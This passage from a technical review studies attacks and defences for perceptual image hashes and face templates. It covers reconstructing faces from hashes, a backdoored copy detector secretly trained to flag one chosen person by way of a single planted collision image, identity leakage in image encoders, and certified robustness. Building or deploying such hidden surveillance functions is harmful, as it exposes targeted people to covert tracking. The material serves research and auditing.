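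The two teams disagree more about what counts as success than about the pictures. A hash of a portrait can reveal the pose, the hair and the pattern of light and dark, but neither team showed that it reveals who the person is. Both used small generators, so larger ones might reveal identity. Even a rough outline of an intimate photograph may also be harmful.

This matters for Take It Down, a service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that helps people remove sexual images taken when they were under 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash and sends only that. The service received 89,000 hashes in 2023. It told users that nobody could recreate an image from a hash, a promise that Hawkes and colleagues call fundamentally wrong. They suggest that people report only images that are already online or likely to appear soon. But a victim who waits may lose the chance to block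 the first upload, and the evidence that PDQ hashes expose anybody's identity is weak.

### Fewer collisions or less leakage

A FaceNet embedding has 128 numbers of one byte each, or 1,024 bits, slightly fewer than PhotoDNA's 1,152. Yet researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from face embeddings and only rough thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes. PhotoDNA encodes the light and dark areas of the whole picture, while a face network uses nearly all its bits to encode what distinguishes one person from another. The information that can be recovered from a code therefore depends on what it was designed to recognise as well as on its length.

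For a given kind of picture, though, the hash length that prevents collisions also helps a thief identify the original. If a hash has an effective length of $n'$ bits, a scanning system that makes $C$ comparisons between unrelated pictures will make $C\cdot 2^{-n'}$ false matches on average. If a thief has one stolen hash and $C$ candidate pictures, the expected number of wrong candidates with the same hash is also $C\cdot 2^{-n'}$. With ten billion comparisons or candidates, an effective length of 30 bits gives about nine false matches or wrong candidates. At 40 bits the expected number is 0.009, so the system hardly ever makes a false match and the thief can almost certainly pick out the right picture.

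The same holds for faces. Telling eight billion people apart takes at least 33 bits. A designer can avoid storing more than the task needs, but can't make a code that identifies people accurately and reveals nothing about who they are. A shorter code also gives an attacker's generator less information for reconstructing the face, as the table for the three hashes shows, but NeuralHash already has too few effective bits to tell portraits apart in large collections.

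Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some bits at random before storing or sending a hash. In their results, flipping a tenth of the bits left the average similarity for varied pictures unchanged. Flipping a fifth lowered it from 0.41 to 0.26 for PhotoDNA. Flipping bits would break a system like Apple's, which required exact matches, and any other system would need a looser threshold, which would produce more false matches.

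### Keeping the network secret

A stolen template is partly protected if the thief doesn't know which network made it. When Han and colleagues fed embeddings to the diffusion model without translating them first, the test networks accepted only 5 to 8 per cent of the resulting faces. Even networks that arrange people in the same way can differ by a rotation, which changes all the numbers in an embedding.

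Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, report a way round this. They trained five inverters on five families of face networks, plus a classifier that sets the weight of each inverter. On templates from six networks not used in training, 35 to 47 per cent of the reconstructions passed at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100. With earlier methods, about 1 per cent passed, no better than strangers. When the new method's reconstructions were compared with other photographs of the same person, about 20 per cent passed.

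If this holds up, an unfamiliar template is no longer safe. But it is hard to see how the method works. Each of the five inverters alone also scored about 1 per cent on unfamiliar templates, and if an unknown network's arrangement is rotated, an attacker can't tell which way from a single template. The networks in the test may have more in common than separately trained networks usually do. An attacker who can submit pictures to the system and read their embeddings doesn't need the method.

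### Encrypted templates

Ordinary encryption protects the templates on a stolen disk, but the system has to decrypt them to compare them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate the distance between two templates while both stay encrypted. Someone who copies the database without the key then has no readable templates from which to reconstruct a face.

The time encryption adds depends on the number of comparisons. In *CipherFace* (2025), it added about 38 milliseconds to a face check that took 1.6 seconds in all, which no user would notice. The encrypted comparison alone took 29 milliseconds, so comparing a face with a million templates one at a time would take about eight hours. *IDFace* (2025) packs templates together so that the computer can process many at once, and searches a million in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unencrypted search. If search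 time grows in proportion to the size of the gallery, searching 10 million would take a little over a second.

Encryption doesn't protect embeddings from whoever holds the key, or from attacks that use the scores the system returns. Razzhigaev and colleagues' search would work just as well against an encrypted gallery, and so would the method Paik and Hwang used to recover embeddings from scores for their MasterFaces. An operator can hide the scores or limit the number of queries, and 40,000 queries about one person should be easy to notice.

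### Transformed templates

The other approach is to scramble each template with a secret specific to that user, in a way that lets the system compare scrambled templates directly. Users cannot replace their faces if the database leaks, but the operator can issue new secrets and enrol everybody again.

Han and colleagues trained their attack on templates scrambled by three such methods. The table shows the share of reconstructions each network accepted, again at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100.

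| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace stop most reconstructions on three of the four networks. MLP-Hash looks much weaker, but its designers meant each user to have their own secret, and Han and colleagues gave every user the same one. Their result therefore applies to operators who share one secret across users, which lets a generator learn to undo a single fixed transformation.

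Giving each person a separate secret slows a large search. The system scrambles the query once to verify one person, using that person's secret, but must scramble it 10 million times to search 10 million people. It also can't use an ordinary index, because the distance between templates scrambled with different secrets is meaningless. Using one secret for everybody makes the search fast again but gives up much of the protection. Personal secrets therefore suit a phone or a border gate better than a police gallery.

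For hashes, Hawkes and colleagues propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would show a platform only the Take It Down hashes that match pictures it already holds. Standard versions of the method are slow for large platforms, which store billions of pictures, and the researchers knew of no existing version that suited the service. Standard versions also find only identical items, but a version for PDQ would have to find near matches without revealing the hashes.

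## A copy detector trained to recognise one person

Encryption and scrambling protect stored hashes from thieves, but not from the organisation that supplies the hash function. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a network that matches an ordinary copy detector at finding copied images and also recognises one chosen person. If phones used this network to look for abuse images, they would also report new photographs of that person.

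The attacker in this study supplies the hash function and the match threshold, perhaps under a government mandate to scan pictures before a messaging service encrypts them. The attacker also has about 100 photographs of the target, can get a few pictures into the database, and sees whatever the system flags. Access to flagged pictures is the most demanding assumption. Apple, for instance, planned to have its own employees review them first, and only for accounts with about 30 matches. Jain and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because possessing abuse images is a crime, so a law might require companies to send flagged pictures to a public authority.

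### Which pictures training treats as alike

Jain and colleagues used the design that had won Facebook's copy-detection competition, the same design that Wong and colleagues had attacked. They trained it contrastively, as Apple did with NeuralHash, producing ten ordinary copy detectors and ten dual-purpose networks, each with a different target. The table shows which pairs of images each kind of training gives similar embeddings, and includes a face network such as FaceNet for comparison.

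| Pair of pictures | Copy detector | Dual-purpose network | Face network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture and its edited copy | Together | Together | Together |
| Two photographs of the target | Apart | Together | Together |
| Two photographs of another person | Apart | Apart | Together |
| The target and another person | Apart | Apart | Apart |

The third row keeps the second function hidden. If the network learned to recognise everybody, an auditor could discover the facial recognition by comparing two photographs of any person. The dual-purpose training therefore treats every photograph of anyone other than the target as a separate picture, even when two show the same person.

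The loss is a weighted sum of two contrastive terms,

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{copy}}+w\,L_{\text{person}},$$

where $w$ sets the importance of recognising the target. A change to the network that helps with the target but damages copy detection raises the first term, so training favours changes that serve both.

The dual-purpose network and the ordinary one have the same layers and the same number of weights, and both output 256 numbers, so someone who inspects the architecture can't tell which pairs the training drew together. Using one network for several tasks is not suspicious in itself. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) does so openly.

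### How well the second function worked

For copy detection, the researchers trained on a million pictures from a collection Facebook released for its competition, and used another million as the database. The faces came from VGGFace2, a public collection with 3.3 million photographs of 9,131 people. They first removed mislabelled pictures and near-duplicates, because a copy detector could find the target just by matching two shots taken a moment apart. The table gives medians.

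| Measure | Ordinary | Dual-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Reported copies that were real | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of another person found, using that person's earlier ones | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False matches with the target, per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |

The second function barely reduced copy-detection performance. The last two rows also rule out two simpler explanations. A network that reacted to any face would have flagged far more than 83 in a million photographs of other people, and one that had learned face recognition in general would have found more than 0.5 per cent of other people's new photographs.

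By the standards of NIST's tests, the detector is a poor face recogniser. It misses a third of the target's photographs and falsely matches about one in 12,000 photographs of other people, though results varied widely between targets. But if the target shares three photographs and the detections are independent, the detector flags at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. The attacker can then run an ordinary face network on the flagged pictures to discard those of other people.

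The ordinary copy detectors found about 1 per cent of the target's new photographs, and none at stricter thresholds. An ordinary copy detector is therefore not a usable face recogniser, as expected, because its training treats two photographs of one person as different pictures. The CelebA collisions in NeuralHash don't contradict this, since they matched similar portraits of different people.

The second function also kept working after most changes to the system. When the threshold was strict enough that 99 per cent of reported copies were genuine, the dual-purpose networks found only 32 per cent of copies but 65.5 per cent of the target's photographs. They found 66.2 per cent of those photographs when the embeddings were converted to 256 bits with random hyperplanes, much as NeuralHash does. The share fell to 54 per cent when the researchers had only 50 photographs of the target for training,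 and to 35 per cent with 25. A single network trained on all ten targets found 51 per cent of their photographs and was no worse at detecting copies. A government could probably do better, since each network took only about 30 hours to train on two graphics cards.

### One added picture

The network can't report the target until the database contains a hash that matches the target's photographs. Adding 100 photographs of a journalist to a database of abuse images would expose the scheme. But training places the embeddings of the target's photographs so close together that adding only their average works almost as well as adding all 100.

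Jain and colleagues therefore needed only one picture that looked as if it belonged in the database but had that average as its hash. They made one for each target by altering a photograph of a dog, which stood in for an illegal image, to force a collision. The altered pictures had a median structural similarity of 0.98 to the originals, and the networks still found 67.2 per cent of the target's photographs.

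An attacker can also misuse an untampered hash function, but needs many more pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* studied an attacker who wants to see the photographs people take at a particular place. An attacker who controlled 5 per cent of the database could obtain more than 40 per cent of those photographs with ordinary NeuralHash or PDQ. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children reportedly holds more than five million hashes, so 5 per cent would be more than 250,000. This task differs from recognising one person, but the comparison suggests how much an attacker gains by choosing how the model is trained.

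### Identity in general image encoders

Jain and colleagues' ordinary networks were all copy detectors. Companies also search photo collections with general image encoders, which are networks trained on a broad range of pictures for many uses. Nobody trains these encoders to recognise faces, but their embeddings can still reveal who is in a picture.

*From Measurement to Mitigation*, an April 2026 study from the identity verification company Persona, measured this leakage in four encoders. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled pictures, and SSCD is a copy detector. The leakage matters to Persona because some businesses want to find reused documents or backgrounds but are not allowed to use face recognition.

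To help the attacker, the researchers trained a simple linear verifier on photographs of 320 people to pick out whatever in the embeddings distinguished one person from another. They set a threshold using 80 other people, aiming to accept one in 10,000 pairs of photographs showing different people, and tested the verifier on a further 80 people. The table shows the share of same-person pairs it accepted before and after the researchers tried to remove the identity information.

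| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | not tried | 79.6% | not tried |

The general encoders reveal far less than ArcFace does, and attempts to reconstruct faces from their embeddings also mostly failed. But the study used small versions of these encoders, and larger ones reveal more. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested several on photographs of 50,000 people, also at a false-match rate of one in 10,000 but without training a verifier. A large CLIP model recognised 31 per cent of true pairs and BLIP2, another network trained on captions, recognised 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for ArcFace.

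The training task seems to matter more than model size. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 100. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a large open version of CLIP recognised 97 per cent of pairs showing the same person, and a small CLIP recognised 84 per cent. No version of DINOv2 exceeded 31 per cent, including one with 1.1 billion parameters. This is probably because web captions often name the people in a picture, so a model that learns to match images with captions also learns to give photographs of the same celebrity similar embeddings. If so, tests on celebrities overstate the leakage for private individuals.

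These encoders recognise people partly by features outside the face. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop to include hair, ears and shoulders, the large open version of CLIP improved from 65 to 82 per cent at the stricter threshold.

An encoder that scores too low at a strict threshold for use at a border gate can still help find people if someone can look through a list of candidates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared photographs embedded by one general encoder with photographs embedded by another, after aligning the two spaces. The right person came first in about 70 per cent of searches on average, but at a false match rate of one in 1,000, most pairings of encoders recognised fewer than 15 per cent of pairs of photographs of the same person.

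### Removing the identity directions

Persona's method, called subspace removal, deletes the directions in which people's average embeddings differ. In an example with three-number embeddings, Anna is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) when photographed at a desk and (0.6, 0, 0.8) on a beach, and Ben is at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) in the same scenes. Their averages are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which differ only in the first number. After the software sets that number to zero and rescales the embeddings to length 1, both desk photographs are at (0, 1, 0) and both beach photographs are at (0, 0, 1), so a search can still find beaches but can't tell Anna from Ben.

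With real embeddings, the researchers subtract the overall average from each person's average and find the $r$ perpendicular directions that account for most of the remaining differences. If these are the columns of a matrix $U$, an embedding $z$ becomes

$$\tilde z=\frac{(I-UU^{\top})z}{\|(I-UU^{\top})z\|}.$$

For CLIP, the method removed 192 of the embedding's 512 directions. This takes a single matrix multiplication, so an operator can add it to an existing search system without retraining the encoder.

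Search remained almost as accurate. In a test that classified pictures by their nearest neighbours, CLIP and the two DINO encoders kept 97 to 100 per cent of their accuracy. SSCD kept only 85 per cent, but in copy detection, the task it was built for, it ranked the right original first 95 per cent as often as before.

Privacy improved less consistently. The researchers describe the remaining leakage as near chance, but chance at this threshold would be 0.01 per cent, and CLIP still reached 13 per cent on CelebA. The figures are also imprecise, because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. The study also reports two different figures for CLIP on CelebA before removal, 19.8 and 7.3 per cent, in what appears to be the same test.

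After removal, a small neural network accepted only 0.5 per cent of CLIP's true pairs on CelebA. This is encouraging, but it is odd that the network did so much worse than the linear verifier, since a nonlinear method can normally use any information a linear one can.

The researchers also report that the directions to remove are nearly the same in both collections, and a set fitted on one worked fairly well on the other. However, their measure of this agreement is weak evidence. It is the cosine of the closest match between any two directions in the two sets, which was above 0.99, but two random sets of 192 directions among 512 would reach about 0.97.

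Subspace removal is unlikely to be a reliable defence against a dual-purpose hash. It finds the directions that separate the people in the data used to fit it, but Jain and colleagues trained their networks to recognise only one person, who would probably not be in that data.

### Which checks would find the hidden function?

An audit of the database would probably miss the added picture, because it looks like the others and hashing it again gives the stored hash. Apple planned to have several organisations vet the hashes, which would make it harder to add a picture unnoticed, but the attack needs only one such picture.

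If the supplier honestly published its training data and code, they would reveal the network's second function, because the data would include many photographs of one person under a single label. But the supplier could publish the data and code for an ordinary copy detector and ship the weights of the network trained to recognise that person. Some of the training data might also be abuse images, which nobody could publish.

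Reproducible training would expose that switch, because an auditor could repeat the published training and compare the weights. This is difficult in practice. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that rounding errors accumulate differently on different types of graphics card, so the same data and random seed can produce different weights. It proposes that the trainer give the auditor extra information to remove these differences. Someone must still inspect the data, because if the published training creates the hidden function, repeating it will create the function again.

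The auditor should also choose the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier who controls these numbers can hide a function from any efficient inspection of the weights and data. The proof covers some simple kinds of model, but not deep networks like these.

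Independent reviewers with access to the network can easily find the second function if they suspect the right person and have that person's photographs. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim the function is undetectable. When they looked without the target's photographs, they saw no obvious difference in the network's internal activity between ordinary pictures and faces, but they compared only averages from one layer of one network. Reviewers could instead test photographs of thousands of people and look for anyone whose pictures the network places unusually close together, which would find a celebrity but probably not a local journalist.

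Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a network's failure to recognise one particular person. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir altered only the last layer of a FaceNet network so that it failed to match two photographs of a chosen celebrity 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy on other people mostly fell by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Most tools that search for hidden functions look for a different kind. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, look for an accessory, such as green sunglasses, that makes a compromised network misbehave. The correct accessory was among their top five candidates 74 per cent of the time, but Jain and colleagues' detector recognises its target without one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect language model's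 weights with those of the model it was adapted from and of a few clean adaptations of that model. A similar comparison might work for hash networks if the supplier disclosed the starting model.

Reviewers could also monitor the system in use, though the total number of false matches would not reveal the hidden purpose. On 1.4 million ordinary photographs, Jain and colleagues' dual-purpose systems produced about 2,774 false matches per million, compared with 2,873 for the ordinary systems. Counting matches for each database entry might expose the added picture, just as a scan for hubs exposes a planted document. The database held a million pictures, so the average entry falsely matched about one photograph in 360 million, whereas the target's entries matched about one in 12,000 photographs of other people. None of these studies tried counting matches this way, and a minimum number of matches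 per account, like Apple's, would hide many of the matches from whoever was counting.

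## CertPHash and DualShield: matching with a guarantee

A hash that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. CertPHash and DualShield therefore provide a proof that no change below a stated size can turn a match into a miss, however an attacker computes the change. CertPHash is a new hash trained for this purpose, while DualShield adds a guarantee to an existing hash. How useful either guarantee is depends mostly on that size.

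### Surviving an attack and ruling one out

Results from attack tests depend heavily on how many queries the attacker makes. Madden and colleagues, in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, allowed about 5,000 queries per picture, and their attacks changed at least 30 per cent of PDQ's bits for no more than 1 per cent of pictures. An earlier attack they cite had reached 73 per cent with up to 8 million queries. They tested their own defence, which flips a tenth of the bits at random, in the same way. It cut the success of one attack on PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent, but an attacker who repeated each query might average out the random flips.

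A certificate starts from a set of allowed changes, such as every pixel value moving by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, and bounds the hash for all of them at once. The simplest method gives each input a range and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, illustrate it with an input between −1 and 2 that a small network multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4, replacing negative numbers with zero after each of the first two steps. The range becomes 0 to 4 after the first step, 0 to 12 after the second and 0 to 48 at the end, so no input between −1 and 2 can produce an output outside 0 to 48.

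The calculated range can be much wider than the true one. Suppose two units output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two ranges separately and gives −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers, so failing to certify an image doesn't show that an attack exists. For one adversarially trained hash of handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues could not certify any images against changes of eight steps, yet an attack making larger changes succeeded on only 19.6 per cent.

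### A hash trained for its certificate

CertPHash is a neural network that learns to reproduce the hashes of an existing system, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, while keeping the calculated ranges narrow. Its training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{evasion}}+\lambda L_{\text{collision}}+\mu L_{\text{func}},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The evasion term is an upper bound on how far any allowed change can move a picture's hash from the one the network is meant to reproduce. The collision term adds a penalty if allowed changes might bring the hashes of two different pictures within the match threshold. The last term keeps the ranges tight early in training, after which its weight falls to zero.

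The table shows the share of 10,000 photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, for which Yang and colleagues could prove that no change of the given size evades a match. CertPHash uses a bound that covers every such change, while adversarial training uses only the worst changes an attack finds.

| Training | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
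| Adversarial, up to 8 steps | 99.96% | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, up to 8 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Eight steps on every pixel value is a large allowance, since the largest change in Struppek and colleagues' evasion attack averaged about half a step. The guarantee could also extend to full-size pictures if the system shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels, because an average can't change by more than the value in it that changes most. An attack with changes somewhat larger than the certified size evaded CertPHash for 1 per cent of photographs, the adversarially trained network for 69 per cent and the ordinary network for 89 per cent.

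CertPHash also handled ordinary edits well. Across 16 kinds of edit, it placed an edited copy closer to its original than an unrelated picture about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for PhotoDNA and 84 per cent for NeuralHash. The comparison probably favours CertPHash, because it was trained on many of these edits and NeuralHash is designed for much larger pictures. These figures are also a poor guide to false matches in a large database, where even one error in a million comparisons can be too many.

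Training took about six hours on one graphics card, five times as long as ordinary training, but hashing a picture afterwards takes no extra time. Adoption would be harder because the proof applies to two outputs of the new network, so any organisation with a list of hashes would have to recompute them from the original pictures.

The guarantee against collisions is much narrower. The software works backwards from each hash to a region that contains every picture close enough to match it, then checks whether the regions for different pictures overlap. This takes too much computation for a network that handles photographs, so Yang and colleagues tried it only on handwritten digits, using a four-layer network. They found no overlap for 95.4 per cent of the digits. For photographs, they could only test an attack, which forced collisions in 19 per cent of cases, down from 90 per cent with ordinary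 training. Slides on *RD-PHash*, a defence for hand-designed hashes, report better results than CertPHash against the attacks tried but leave certification to future work.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Sun and colleagues designed DualShield for platforms that want to keep their existing hash. Using randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to the query and the stored reference picture, hashes both and compares them, then repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority decision. To change the result, an attacker must now move most of the noisy copies past the matching threshold, whereas before it was enough to move one picture just past it.

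Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. The decision stays the same for every change to the query shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The length of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.99865$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 3 and the certified radius $R$ is 0.3.

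The noisy copies form a cloud around the query, and 0.135 per cent of them fail to match. The worst case for the defender is that all the failures lie behind a flat boundary in the direction the attacker moves. In a normal distribution, a boundary that cuts off the last 0.135 per cent is three standard deviations from the centre, or 0.3 here. The attacker has to move the query that far before half the cloud lies behind the boundary and the majority changes. Any other arrangement of the failures requires at least as long a move.

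The system estimates $p$ from 5,000 comparisons, using a lower limit that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if all 5,000 match, that limit is $0.001^{1/5000}$, or 0.99862, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes that Sun and colleagues tested have this average radius under the full defence, and NeuralHash has 0.2987. The reported radius of about 0.3 is therefore the most the procedure can certify with 5,000 comparisons, and it doesn't show which hash is more robust. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to about 0.36.

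### Altering the picture before publication

Some reference pictures lie close to the threshold, where noisy comparisons give inconsistent results. DualShield therefore also hardens a picture before its owner publishes it. It adds a pattern that makes edited copies match more reliably under noise, while unrelated pictures still don't match. Anyone who later downloads the picture to alter it starts from the hardened version.

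Sun and colleagues attacked 300 pairs of pictures for each hash, limiting the length of the changes to 40, 90 and 180. The table shows the share of attacks that evaded a match.

| | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, average of eight hashes | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box, average of eight hashes | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| White-box on NeuralHash, length 40 | 100% | 43.7% | 0% |
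| White-box on NeuralHash, length 90 | 100% | 76.0% | 1.7% |
| White-box on NeuralHash, length 180 | 100% | 94.3% | 60.0% |
| Average certified radius | none for most hashes | 0.252 | 0.299 |

The 60 per cent in the fifth row is less serious than it looks, because the attack changes the picture so much. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, a change of length 180 alters each value by about 52 brightness steps on average, and the structural similarity between the attacked picture and the hardened one falls to about 0.20. At length 40, where hardened NeuralHash resisted every attack, the similarity is 0.74.

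The black-box figures are weaker evidence because the attack succeeded only 20.6 per cent of the time even without a defence, whereas Wong and colleagues' black-box attack on a different hash succeeded on every picture. The white-box attacker is supposed to know the defence, but from Sun and colleagues' description, the attack seems to have been computed against the hash without noise and then tested on noisy copies. An attack that took the noise into account might do better, and Sun and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

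Hardening also changes pictures more than Sun and colleagues' word "imperceptible" suggests. For the six hashes not taken from CertPHash, the average structural similarity between original and hardened pictures ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, well below the 0.96 for Struppek and colleagues' forced collisions. Sun and colleagues note that a publisher can use a weaker pattern, which changes the picture less but also protects it less.

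Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Each certified decision requires 5,100 noisy comparisons, including the 100 used to choose the majority. At the volume Wong and colleagues assumed for WhatsApp, 4.5 billion pictures a day, the service would have to compute about 23 trillion hashes daily. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a certificate that takes only one run of the network. It applies to networks whose output can't change by more than a known multiple of the change in the input. Ghazanfari and colleagues (2024), in *LipSim*, built a learned measure of image similarity this way and tested it on image search. Like CertPHash, this approach requires a new network.

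### How little a radius of 0.3 covers

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. A change of length 0.3, spread evenly over them, moves each by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Rounding the values to whole steps, as a program does when it saves an edited picture, typically produces a change of length 1.0, more than three times the certified radius.

Struppek and colleagues measured attacks on undefended NeuralHash using smaller pictures than DualShield's and a different pixel scale. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the lengths of their changes must be halved for comparison. Their pictures also have about half as many values, so a change with the same average size per value is 1.42 times as long on DualShield's pictures.

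| Length of change | As measured | On DualShield's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping at least one bit of NeuralHash | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Forcing a NeuralHash collision | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| DualShield's certified radius | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The average attack that flipped a single bit was therefore longer than DualShield's certified radius. To evade a match in Sun and colleagues' tests, an attacker has to flip more than a fifth of the bits, which takes an even longer change. The proof is correct, but it rules out few of the attacks that worked on undefended NeuralHash. DualShield's useful result comes from tests, in which it withstood attacks more than 130 times as long as the certified radius. CertPHash's guarantee of eight steps per value is roughly 90 times as large as DualShield's when both are measured as an average change per value, but it was proved only for thumbnails.

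### Crops, old pictures and forced collisions

Even a slight rotation moves a picture's edges across pixels and changes many pixel values by a large amount, so neither certificate covers it. DualShield makes some ordinary edits more likely to evade matching. NeuralHash recognised every copy with the lightest crop or smallest rotation in the test without DualShield, but missed 27 per cent of the cropped copies and 14 per cent of the rotated ones with it. For SSCD, the copy detector, misses rose from 2 to 79 per cent for crops and from 1.3 to 69 per cent for rotations. Yet the white-box attacks evaded the protected SSCD only 3.3 per cent of the time. Compression caused no misses in either hash. Perhaps the hardening pattern works only while its pixels stay roughly in place.

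Hardening also comes too late for pictures already in circulation, including the abuse images in existing databases, which nobody could lawfully republish in hardened form anyway. Only the figures for smoothing alone apply to these pictures, and in those tests the weakest white-box attack evaded NeuralHash 43.7 per cent of the time. Smoothing requires the reference picture, but platforms usually receive only its hash. The organisation holding the picture could send the hashes of 5,100 noisy copies, but for NeuralHash that would take about 61 kilobytes per picture instead of 12 bytes.

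DualShield suits a news agency or picture library better, which can harden each photograph before releasing it. The publisher still has to act before the attacker does, as does someone who cloaks a photograph.

Sun and colleagues did not try to prevent forced collisions. Their formula would certify a non-match in the same way as a match, but only against changes with a length below 0.3, whereas the changes that forced collisions in NeuralHash had an average length of 14.8. Using a second, different hash, as Apple planned, is still the more practical defence.

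### Why a living face cannot be hardened

DualShield's hardening works because anyone trying to evade a match starts from a copy the publisher has already altered. A face recognition system takes a new photograph each time, and the face it photographs carries no such alteration. The operator could alter the stored photograph, but not the one the attacker starts from.

The operator could still use smoothing by adding noise to copies of each new photograph and comparing them with a fixed template. The radius formula would hold because the attacker controls only the new photograph. However, a face network that hasn't been trained on noisy pictures may give inconsistent answers. The results for NeuralHash without hardening suggest that this could be a significant problem, since smoothing certified a radius of 0.2 for only 51 per cent of matching pairs.

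Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proposed a certificate that needs no noise. They used a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input does. Most face systems compare angles, so the length of the embedding before rescaling matters. If that length is $\ell$, a change of length $r$ can turn the embedding by at most the angle whose sine is $r/\ell$. A match at angle $\theta$ is then safe under a threshold angle $\tau$ as long as

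$$r<\ell\sin(\tau-\theta).$$

A true pair 53 degrees apart is 15 degrees inside FaceNet's threshold of about 68 degrees. The pair still matches after any change to one embedding shorter than 0.26 if that embedding has length 1, or shorter than 2.6 if it has length 10. Paik and colleagues found that applying a training method to typical face systems gave very small radii. One likely reason is that losses such as ArcFace's depend only on angles, so making the embeddings longer doesn't reduce the loss. They proposed another method that gives larger radii.

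Adversarial training is the more common defence for faces. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that it improves the robustness of networks such as ArcFace but often lowers their accuracy on unaltered photographs, because it distorts the embedding space. Newer variants reduce this loss of accuracy. The survey also describes FaceGuard, a module that detects and cleans altered pictures without changing the face network.

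Results for hashes suggest that adversarial training alone gives limited protection. In Yang and colleagues' study, attacks evaded the adversarially trained hash on 69 per cent of photographs. *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) also uses adversarial training, and Sun and colleagues' white-box attacks evaded it every time when it had no other protection, though they made large changes to the images.

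Many attacks on faces aren't small changes. A patch that alters 5 per cent of the 76,800 input values of FaceNet's NN3 by 0.3 each has a length of about 19. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) generated new faces instead of slightly altering existing photographs, and reported that even the certified face network may be vulnerable. A guarantee for photographs close to a genuine one doesn't apply to a generated face.

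### Does resistance cause false matches?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that resistance to small changes can make a model ignore changes that matter. Suppose two scanned forms differ only in one digit of an account number and are a distance of 5 apart. A system guaranteed to accept every picture within a distance of 6 from the first form must also accept the second. In the extreme case, a hash that gives every picture the same code has an unlimited certified radius but can't tell any two pictures apart.

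DualShield's certified radius is far too small to force such errors, because two pictures 0.3 apart are practically identical. But the argument applies to the largest changes in its tests. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated photographs are about 310 apart. Guarantees of radius 180 around both would overlap, and any picture in the overlap would have to match both.

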